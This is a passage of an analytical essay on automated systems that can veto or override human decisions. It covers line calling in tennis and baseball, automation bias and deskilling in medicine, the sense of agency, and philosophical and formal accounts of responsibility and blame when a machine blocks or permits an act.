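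Major League Baseball adopted a similar arrangement in 2026, when it let players appeal ball and strike calls to a tracking system. The system overturned 54% of 10,557 challenged calls, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players mostly challenge calls they believe are wrong, so this figure is not the umpires' overall error rate. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How* compared the start of the 2026 season with the same weeks of 2025. For a six-foot batter, the area in which umpires usually called a strike had shrunk from about 454 to 439 square inches. The 2026 area was almost the same size when measured from the umpires' original calls, before any challenges, so the umpires themselves were calling differently. But the league had redefined the strike zone that season, and they may simply have been following the new definition.

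### Wimbledon without line judges

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with automatic calling, which left no line judge's call for the machine to veto. The chair umpire remained and could still rule on a ball if the system failed.

In the fourth round at Wimbledon, someone switched off the ball tracking on Centre Court by mistake during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. It was off for three points before anyone noticed, according to Fendrich's *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (2025), or for one game, according to BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025). Two officials should have told the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, but did not.

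Helwerth ruled on two of the points himself. On the other, Kartal hit the ball clearly long, no call came, and Helwerth stopped play and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova had been one point from winning the game and lost it, though she won the match. She said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had thought the ball was out.

If so, he had the authority to make the call and the right answer, but did not make it. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed that he felt he had not seen the ball properly. An official who normally waits for a machine's call has less reason to watch the line, and may doubt what he sees when the call does not come. One incident cannot establish that this happened, but it does show that a person who keeps the formal power to decide may not use it when the machine fails.

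The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. Bolton had just insisted that the system was not AI and needed people to make sure it was working. Almog and colleagues, however, class Hawk-Eye as AI because it uses machine learning to predict where the ball lands. The change prevents a repeat of the mistake, but it removes one way to stop the tracking if it goes wrong.

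The whole system can also go down. CNA's *Line calling system glitch halts play at baking hot Wimbledon qualifying* reports that a power failure disabled line calling at Wimbledon's qualifying tournament in June 2026, stopping play on every court for around an hour. The matches could have continued if line judges had been on hand. The French Open still employs line judges, partly because it is unwilling to lose human control, according to The Indian Express' *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (2026).

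### Following advice that is wrong

Advice usually arrives before a person decides, so it can influence the decision itself, whereas a tennis umpire under review makes a call first and learns later whether the machine's result matches. **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It includes acting on bad advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Vetoes can also lead people to miss problems, since a doctor who is used to blocks may take the absence of one as a sign that an order is safe.

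*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The experiment measured the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

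| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion they received was wrong. The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones but did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so it does not show how accurate they would have been alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, and the radiologists' ratings did not affect any patients.

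An experiment with 223 health professionals included an unaided baseline. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below that baseline. Advice can therefore improve decisions on average while making some worse, and the patients it harms are different from those it helps.

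The bias gets worse when disagreeing takes even a little extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. A soft veto relies on this kind of effort to make people think again, but the effort may instead make them give in, whether or not the machine is right.

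People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public, and found that both groups did this more often than they followed incorrect AI advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow bad advice, but seemed no more willing to accept good advice. Training people to be sceptical of a machine may therefore not teach them when to be sceptical. In the earlier formula, a warning compares better with a hard veto when operators heed correct warnings and dismiss false ones, which takes more than general distrust.

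Studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their own jobs. The mammogram experiment is an exception because the radiologists showed the bias in their ordinary work, though the ten correct suggestions at the start had given them a reason to trust the advice.

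### What doctors gain and fear from advice

Less experienced people have the most to gain from good advice. In a randomised trial in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than students without one. They also did better than the model alone, so they cannot just have been copying its answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the gain disappeared.

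Whether such help increases a doctor's autonomy depends partly on what "autonomy" means. A junior doctor who understands more of the possible diagnoses is better able to act on their own reasons, provided they weigh the suggestions rather than just adopt them. Research on doctors mostly uses the word in a broader professional sense, which covers control over treatment, workload, earnings and how others evaluate their work.

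Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, found only seven qualitative studies of how AI might affect doctors' autonomy. In five, doctors worried that AI would weaken their control over clinical decisions. In four, participants thought it could strengthen that control, especially for less experienced doctors, by confirming their decisions or suggesting options they had not considered. Some also feared being held liable for disagreeing with the AI. But only one of the seven studies set out to recruit doctors who had used medical AI, and the others mostly recorded what people expected of systems they had seen described.

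*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reports interviews with seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI adviser on antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, and all thought doctors should keep making the decisions. One said that a contrary suggestion from the AI would make them feel uncertain. Some expected that savings from AI would lead to pressure over costs, and one imagined health insurers urging doctors to listen to the AI.

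Seven short interviews, meant mainly to test the questions, provide little evidence. The doctors were also describing software that only advised them and left them free to choose another antibiotic, so their calm about it is a poor guide to how they would react to software that refused the order. People are also bad at noticing automation bias in themselves, because a doctor influenced by a wrong suggestion will usually think the resulting opinion is their own.

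### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists can ask people directly how much control they felt, but people may say what they think they ought to say. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure based on how people perceive time. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced it in *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002). Participants watched a fast-moving clock hand, pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone.

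Participants judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either occurred alone, so the action and its effect seemed closer together than they were. When the researchers made the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the two events seemed further apart. The apparent shortening of the interval is called **intentional binding**, and researchers have often taken stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In a simpler version of the test, people estimate the interval between their action and its effect.

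Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues applied the simpler version to automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid conflicts with other traffic. The autopilot's settings ranged from giving little help to doing the whole job. The more it did, the longer the intervals participants reported and the less control they said they felt. This was early evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency in a realistic task, but the autopilot took over people's work rather than blocking their actions.

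Being given orders seems to have a similar effect. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues either let participants choose whether to give another person a mild electric shock for a small payment or told them what to do. Participants estimated longer intervals between a key press and its effect when they followed orders than when they chose for themselves. The orders came from a human experimenter, so the study is only indirect evidence about soldiers taking direction from an AI.

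An experiment much closer to a veto had the opposite result. Wen, Yamashita and Asama, in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), asked people to use two keys to steer a moving dot, which responded after a delay, into a square. In one condition, the computer ignored their mistaken commands. Participants reached the square more easily and reported feeling more in control, although the computer had discarded a large share of their commands.

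The drivers who disliked being unable to change lanes seem to contradict this, but they could feel the car blocking a manoeuvre they had chosen. People controlling the delayed dot could not easily tell which key presses had counted, and they could easily take credit for success. A designer could therefore make a veto feel better by hiding it, but that would be a poor reason to hide it, because operators who do not know that the system is correcting them cannot learn from its corrections or object to the wrong ones.

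The time-based measure is also in serious doubt. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues used virtual reality to show people the same sights and sounds whether or not they acted. The perceived interval shortened just as much when they had not acted. The simplest explanation is that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not they are the cause. If so, weaker binding under automation may show only that the link between the two events had become less obvious.

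Even a perfect measure of the feeling would not show whether a person had the power to act differently or whether they decided well. It also would not show whether they deserve blame, because someone who feels like a bystander may still have caused the harm knowingly.

### Losing the skill to decide well

Automation bias can cause bad decisions while a machine is in use and disappear when it is switched off, but loss of skill remains. Many of the doctors in the interview studies worried about losing skill, but measurements of it are scarcer.

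The most discussed recent study comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. All the doctors were experienced, so trainees who had never learned to work without AI cannot explain the fall.

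The drop in detection may still have another cause. The study was observational, and the patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first. In the same three months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Something else had probably changed as well, unless the AI was useless or the loss of skill outweighed its help. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors might instead have paid less attention on days without the AI, which would be easier to reverse.

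Research in aviation, which has a longer history of automation, suggests that some skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

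Beginners risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone sat unaided. A version that gave hints written with teachers' input, instead of simply giving answers, largely avoided the harm. The inexperienced doctors who gain most from AI advice may therefore learn least while they have it, unless the advice makes them do some of the work themselves.

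All this evidence concerns machines that advise or take over. A veto may do less damage, because the operator still has to decide before the machine responds and can learn from an explained block. The tennis umpires still made every call, and their calls during rallies seem to have improved. But a veto also prevents operators from experiencing what happens beyond the limit it enforces. The crew of Air France Flight 447 did not recognise that their aircraft had stalled, and in normal operation that aircraft does not let its pilots stall it.

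## Who is morally responsible for what was blocked and what was let through

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if the person had both control and knowledge, and a machine with a veto can weaken either. For example, a pilot who fails to recognise a stall because the aircraft has always prevented stalls before has a partial excuse, because the pilot was holding the controls but did not know what was happening.

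### Control and knowledge

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) states the control condition as a requirement that the person caused or contributed to the outcome. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) also requires that the person decided freely and had suitable alternatives. Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black calls the need for alternatives into question.

To meet the knowledge condition, a person must understand the situation well enough to see what the action may lead to. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is reasonable. A doctor who didn't know that a patient was taking warfarin has no excuse if the chart listed it.

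People can meet both conditions for a decision without meeting them for its result. This matters a great deal under a veto, because the machine can block the decision before it takes effect.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic without looking at the chart, and the software correctly blocks it. The patient doesn't bleed, so there is no harm to be responsible for. The doctor is still responsible for a careless order, and was just as careless as a colleague whose identical order went through at a hospital with no block. Whoever set the rule deserves the credit for the patient's safety.

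In a wrongful veto, the doctor knows that the patient needs the drug and orders it. If the veto is hard, the doctor can no longer control whether the patient gets that drug, but may be able to find another treatment. A soft veto leaves the doctor some control, and with it some responsibility. If Strom is right about the forgotten telephone calls in Philadelphia, the doctors there share responsibility for the delays with the hospital, which had made treatment depend on a busy person remembering a call.

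Suppose a doctor orders a dangerous drug, the system fails to block it, and the patient bleeds. The doctor had full control, so any excuse has to come from the knowledge condition, namely that the doctor thought the system would have blocked the order. That excuse works only if the doctor had good reason to think the system checked for this danger. The Philadelphia software checked one pair of drugs, so doctors could not treat the absence of a block as evidence that any other pair was safe. A hospital that let its doctors believe the software checked other pairs would share the blame.

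When the operator overrides a veto and harm follows, both conditions usually hold, since the operator made the choice after a warning. But a warning gives the operator little information if the system flags too many safe actions. In the invented example used earlier to compare vetoes with warnings, about six in ten flagged actions were safe. A doctor who overrides the block for a good reason and arranges daily blood checks may also deserve no blame even if the patient bleeds, because the risk was worth taking.

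Operators' own sense of responsibility is a poor guide to who is morally responsible. Faas and colleagues had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble. For each video, participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to one group. For the other groups, it in effect vetoed all but four, two or one of the actions by greying out the rest as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

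People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two or six, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less. There was no detectable difference between having two options and having six. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not rise to compensate for the single-option group's lower sense of responsibility. Only the single-option group made better decisions than the rest, so restricting options improved safety only when it also made people feel less responsible. But no participant could have prevented the last crash, whatever options they had, so the stronger sense of responsibility among people with a choice does not show that they were more responsible for it.

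### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias and Sparrow, writing separately, argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Put together, their argument runs as follows.

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a learning machine does in a particular case.
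3. Its makers and users are therefore not responsible for the harm it does in that case, unless they were negligent.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Someone ought to be responsible for a harm of this kind.
6. There is therefore a responsibility gap.

Matthias concentrates on the second premise. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the manufacturer cannot remove them all without stopping the learning.

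He contrasts such machines with ordinary programs, whose developers can inspect and correct every line and are rightly responsible when the program goes wrong. By his account, then, a flight limit or the Philadelphia block leaves no gap in responsibility. Many trained systems fall between the two, because the developer stops the training before release. Testers can try such a system on thousands of cases, but they cannot tell from its code what it will do in the next one.

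*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives more support to the fourth and fifth premises. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. The commanding officer's orders influenced the aircraft's choice but did not determine it. And nobody can punish the aircraft, since punishment requires the capacity to suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to be in control but understands too little to be fully responsible.

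Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, because respect for enemies requires it and grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find another way to deal with the responsibility gap.

Sparrow's argument applies less easily to a veto than Matthias's. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer took that risk. He denies that the same reasoning covers a weapon that chooses its own targets, although he admits the difference is hard to explain. A model that screens prescriptions seems much closer to the artillery. Its errors are a risk the hospital took by installing it, and it has no aims of its own that could come between the hospital's decision and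 the result.

### Where a veto could leave a gap

A correct veto leaves no gap in responsibility, because no harm occurs. When the operator overrides a veto, the operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, unless they had too little time to think.

A missed veto could leave a responsibility gap if the operator and the rule-setter each had good reason to rely on the other. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because an AI display has marked it as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the display for nearly all the relevant information. A doctor who relies on a good screening system is in a similar position, but usually has more time and a chart to read. In both cases a person chose the harmful action, so an inquiry can start with that choice.

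Responsibility for a wrongful veto is harder to assign, because the only person who decided anything about the case decided correctly. In one hypothetical case, a hospital gives a trained model a hard veto over all prescriptions. A patient with a rare infection needs an unusually high dose. The doctor orders it, the model blocks it because it resembles past overdoses, and the patient dies. The doctor tried to do the right thing, and the model is not a moral agent. The hospital had tested the model on 100,000 past orders, but none was like this one.

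Some harms are nobody's fault, and the harm from the blocked prescription might be one of them. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, no one is responsible, and society bears the loss. The blocked prescription feels different because it looks like a decision. A pharmacist who refused the same dose would have to defend the refusal, so it seems someone should have to defend the AI system's refusal too.

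### Responsibility for the rule

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that there are no responsibility gaps, because either nobody deserves blame for the harm or the blame falls indirectly on the people behind the machine, such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. For a veto, those people also include whoever set the rule, which here is the hospital that decided to give the model a hard veto.

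To be indirectly responsible, the hospital need only have been able to foresee that some patients would be unlike those in its tests and that the model would wrongly block some of them. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee against an error. That is true of any one lift on a given day, but a hospital choosing between a hard and a soft veto is setting a policy for thousands of patients, and for that it needs to know error rates. If it chose a hard veto, it is to blame for leaving patients without a quick way around it.

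This reply is weaker where the danger was unforeseeable. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) makes unforeseen harm the central problem, but harm that nobody foresaw is different from harm that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the hospital had tested the model thoroughly, acted on complaints, and had a senior pharmacist on call to release blocked orders within minutes, but the pharmacist was dealing with another emergency when the call came. The death would then be much more like the loss of the Mars vehicle.

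Another reply is that many people share responsibility. The developer chose the training data, a committee set the threshold for a block, and a manager decided how many pharmacists to have on call. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to older puzzles. One is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that no one's part seems large enough to blame. Another is whether a group can itself be responsible. If a hospital can be responsible as an organisation, it may be to blame for a bad arrangement that no single employee chose. If it cannot, several people may each deserve a little blame, which the patient's family may find inadequate.

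Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous military device does. A hospital's medical director could do the same for an AI system's vetoes. If a veto led to a patient's death, the family would then have someone with a duty to explain it and make amends. But agreeing to take on that duty would not make the director deserve blame for the death. The proposal therefore helps more with accountability than with moral responsibility.

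Other critics think the idea of a responsibility gap is itself confused. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call it incoherent and want to replace it with the "control gap", a mismatch between the control an agent exercises and the control it morally ought to have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) splits the concept into problems of knowledge and problems of control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the trouble to how people think about responsibility in general, not to advanced machines.

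These critics are probably right that a harm without a culprit is not a paradox. But a patient's family can accept that nobody is to blame for one refusal and still ask whether the hospital should have run that risk. When a veto is wrongful, that question can be answered in almost every realistic case, because a person decided how binding the veto would be and who could lift it.

### A score for causal responsibility

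Responsibility shared among several parties raises the question of how much each one contributed. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure this. In Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, a party that did not cause an outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. A party that did has a degree of

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before this party's choice alone decides the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one more switch mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

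We can apply the definition to a veto by assuming that an act happens only if the operator asks for it and the machine permits it. Chockler and Halpern do not discuss this case, but the scores below follow from their definition.

| Operator | Machine | Result | Operator's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Permits | The act happens | 1 | 1 |
| Asks | Refuses | The act does not happen | 0 | 1 |
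| Does not ask | Would have permitted | The act does not happen | 1 | 0 |
| Does not ask | Would have refused | The act does not happen | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, either party alone could have prevented the act. In the second row, the operator's request did nothing to prevent the act, so the operator is not a cause of its absence. In the last row, the operator's choice would have mattered only if the machine had been set to permit the act. That is one change, so *k* is 1 for the operator, and it is 1 for the machine by the same reasoning.

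The first row implies that a doctor who orders a harmful drug scores 1 whether no software checks the order or software checks it and lets it through. Adding a gate that permits the act does not lower the operator's causal score, and neither would adding four more. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one party's score of 1 doesn't reduce another's. A party's score falls when the others would have produced the same result anyway, as in the 11–0 election. This can happen when an act is blocked. If an act needs five approvals and all five parties refuse, each scores only 1/5 for blocking it.

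A soft veto changes the second row. Suppose a blocked doctor could get the drug released by phoning the pharmacy, but does not call. Either a different software setting or a phone call would have got the drug released, so the block and the failure to call each score 1. If the doctor calls and nobody answers, the unanswered phone scores 1 and the doctor's decision to call scores 0. This fits the earlier judgement that a soft veto leaves the operator with some responsibility for a wrongful block.

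The scores depend on how one describes the situation. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A simple model that records only who threw gives Suzy a score of 1/2. A more detailed one that also records whose rock hit the bottle can give her 1. With a veto, the main choice is what to enter in the machine's place. Entering the hospital's decision to set the rule gives the hospital the machine's score, which is more useful to anyone looking for a person to hold responsible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, since people's causal judgements depend on it. Where software almost never blocks an order, people may well see a refusal as the cause of a harm and overlook the other factors that contributed.

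### Why a causal score is not blame

A score of 1 means that a person's choice made the difference, whether or not the person could have known it would. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom unknowingly has live bullets. That marksman scores 1 for the prisoner's death and the others score 0, although all ten knew the same thing when they fired.

They therefore define a separate degree of blame as the responsibility a person could expect to bear, given what they believed before acting. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. If a doctor had no idea that a drug was dangerous and gave it to a patient with high blood pressure, who died from it, the doctor may have a causal score of 1 but a degree of blame of 0. A lawyer could reply that the doctor ought to have known, and a calculation that assumed that knowledge would give a much higher degree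 of blame.

A gate can lower the operator's degree of blame. In the invented figures used earlier, one action in 50 is unsafe and the machine catches 95% of unsafe actions. Suppose that every unsafe action that goes ahead does harm, and that the doctor knows these rates and nothing else about the patient. Without the machine, the doctor's degree of blame for ordering the drug is 1/50. With a hard veto, it falls to 1/1,000, because the machine will probably stop the order if it is unsafe. If the patient is still harmed, the doctor's causal score is 1 with or without the machine. A doctor who stops reading charts because of the machine loses the reduction in blame, since the calculation should then use what the chart would have shown.

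Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is not a full measure of moral blame. They say that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. A doctor who orders a risky drug because every other treatment has failed could therefore have the same degree of blame as one who orders it wanting the patient dead.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test than Chockler and Halpern's, and this test does produce gaps, where no one is responsible. A party is responsible only if it had an action that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. The paper's example is clemency for prisoners on death row, which in many US states needs the support of both a board and the governor. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board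 could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board, so neither is responsible. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each has a responsibility of 1/2 if both were against clemency, and the board has a responsibility of 1 if the governor would have granted it.

A doctor who expects a block and never places the order is in the board's position. The doctor could not have guaranteed that the patient would get the drug, and the software had no order to block. It seems wrong to conclude that the doctor bears no responsibility, since people are not usually excused from trying because they might fail. Jiang and Naumov credit their principle to Frankfurt, but he stated it in order to attack it, and he described a necessary condition for responsibility, which they treat as a full definition.

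Jiang and Naumov's test gives a more useful result when a harmful act goes ahead, because each party could have guaranteed that it didn't happen. They call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame". Each party can blame the other, although neither's causal share is any smaller. If one party is a machine, they suggest that its responsibility should probably pass to its owner or manufacturer.

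### Measuring the human share by information

Chockler and Halpern's score looks back at a single event. The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer wanted a figure that designers could calculate in advance, as an average over everything a system might encounter. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share of responsibility as

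*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is what the person and machine together end up doing, and *Y* is everything the machine has sensed, concluded and selected. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows *Y*. The model attributes this remainder to the person. The person's share is 1 if the outcome is independent of *Y*, and 0 if *Y* is enough to predict it perfectly.

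Suppose an operator wants to act on half of all occasions, and a machine blocks the act on one occasion in ten, regardless of what the operator wants. The operator's share under the measure is then about 91%. If the machine blocks the act on half of all occasions, the share falls to about 62%. But whenever an act goes ahead, the operator still scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. An operator, who has some independent information about each object, always makes the final decision. The operator's share of responsibility depends most on how well the operator and the system can each tell targets from objects that resemble them. If the system is more than twice as good at this as the operator, the operator's share drops below 20%, and if it is three times as good, the share is close to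 zero. A rational operator will nearly always follow the recommendations of a much better system, so anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision. This is true whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it.

A human kept in the loop may therefore contribute almost nothing, despite having full authority. This is consistent with Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives an operator who approves an attack a score of 1 for it because the operator could have prevented it. Across a thousand attacks, replacing the operator with a rule that follows the machine would still change very few results. Anyone who blames the operator for a typical error, and so makes them a "moral crumple zone", is relying on the operator's power to prevent that one attack and ignoring how little the operator affects the results overall.

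The operator's measured share rises if the operator and the machine's designers have different values. If one requires far stronger evidence than the other before attacking, the operator's share can reach 40–50%, even though the machine is three times as good at recognising targets. An operator who cares more than the designers did about sparing civilians, for example, has a reason to depart from the machine's advice.

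These figures apply to a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a system that showed a red or green signal. For students with a hard version of the task and an accurate system, the best human share under the model was 12%. Their actual share was 46% because they trusted their own eyes too much, and they did worse than they would have by always following the signal.

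A larger human share is therefore not always better. A deeper limitation is that the measure counts whatever the machine's data cannot predict as the person's contribution, so an inspector who ignored the items and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. If an inspector examined every item without looking at the signal and was always right, their share would be 0% beside a machine that was also always right, even though they made every decision for good reasons and deserve credit for them. The measure shows how much difference a person makes to a system's results, which is useful to know before paying for human oversight, but it cannot show whether that person decided well or deserves blame.

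## Who is blamed and who must answer when things go wrong

After an accident, people usually decide whom to blame long before anyone has established what happened. Their judgement matters because some of them will sit on juries and many can put pressure on regulators. But the party the public blames may not be the one that has to answer in court. For example, most people may blame the pilot and few the company, even though the pilot never has to testify and the company has to explain its software to several courts.

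### Blame when a person and a machine share the driving

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), people read short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. A primary driver operates the car, and a secondary driver watches and steps in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a person or a machine. When a person drives and a machine can override them, as in Toyota's Guardian system, the machine has a power much like a veto. In Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the person can override it.

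The researchers used two scenarios. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver correctly stays on course and the secondary driver steers the car into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. If the secondary driver is a machine, the missed intervention corresponds to a missed veto. The bad intervention is more like the Qantas flight whose computers pushed the nose down than like a blocked prescription, because the machine itself takes a harmful action instead of only stopping the driver.

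In Study 1, 786 people in the United States rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings. After a bad intervention, the driver who had made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the other, and whether the mistaken driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference.

After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, the human's blame score was about 17 points higher than the machine's. A machine in the secondary role scored 53.4 when the primary driver was human, but 68 when a machine held both roles, even though it had done the same thing. The primary machine's score also fell, to 57.2, when its partner was human. In Study 2, a machine that drove alone scored 75.6, while one that backed up a human driver scored 48.5.

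People were therefore willing to blame machines, but blamed them less when a person was also at fault. Awad and colleagues do not settle on a reason. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, suggests that the public does not yet see these cars as agents that decide freely.

The effect was much smaller in the most representative sample. In Study 4, people recruited online read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, and the human scored about 11 points higher than the machine. In Study 5, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans did the same task, and the gap was only 2.6 points, though still statistically significant. The human got more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups the researchers compared. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly and that legislators may have to set safety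 standards instead, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning.

Hypothetical cases let researchers change one thing, such as whether the secondary driver is a machine, and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with real crashes. But researchers also tell participants who made a mistake, which people often dispute after a real crash. Jurors hear evidence and legal instructions, and news reports add upsetting details. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whom people tend to blame when they hear a simple account than of how a trial would end.

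Later studies have found both more and less blame for machines. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people stories in which a car had been driving itself for a long time and suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. Participants held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but did not blame the driver any less.

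Participants assigned about equal blame to a driver who chose to read the news and a driver whose mind wandered after a long stretch with nothing to do. Blaming the first driver is reasonable, because choosing to read reduced the driver's ability to respond, but blaming the second is harder to justify.

In experiments by Peng Liu and colleagues, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, people assigned more blame when automation had caused a crash than when a human driver had, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. The experiments compared crashes with a single cause, so they do not contradict the finding about shared mistakes. They do conflict with the finding that a bad intervention attracts about as much blame whether a human or an automated system makes it.

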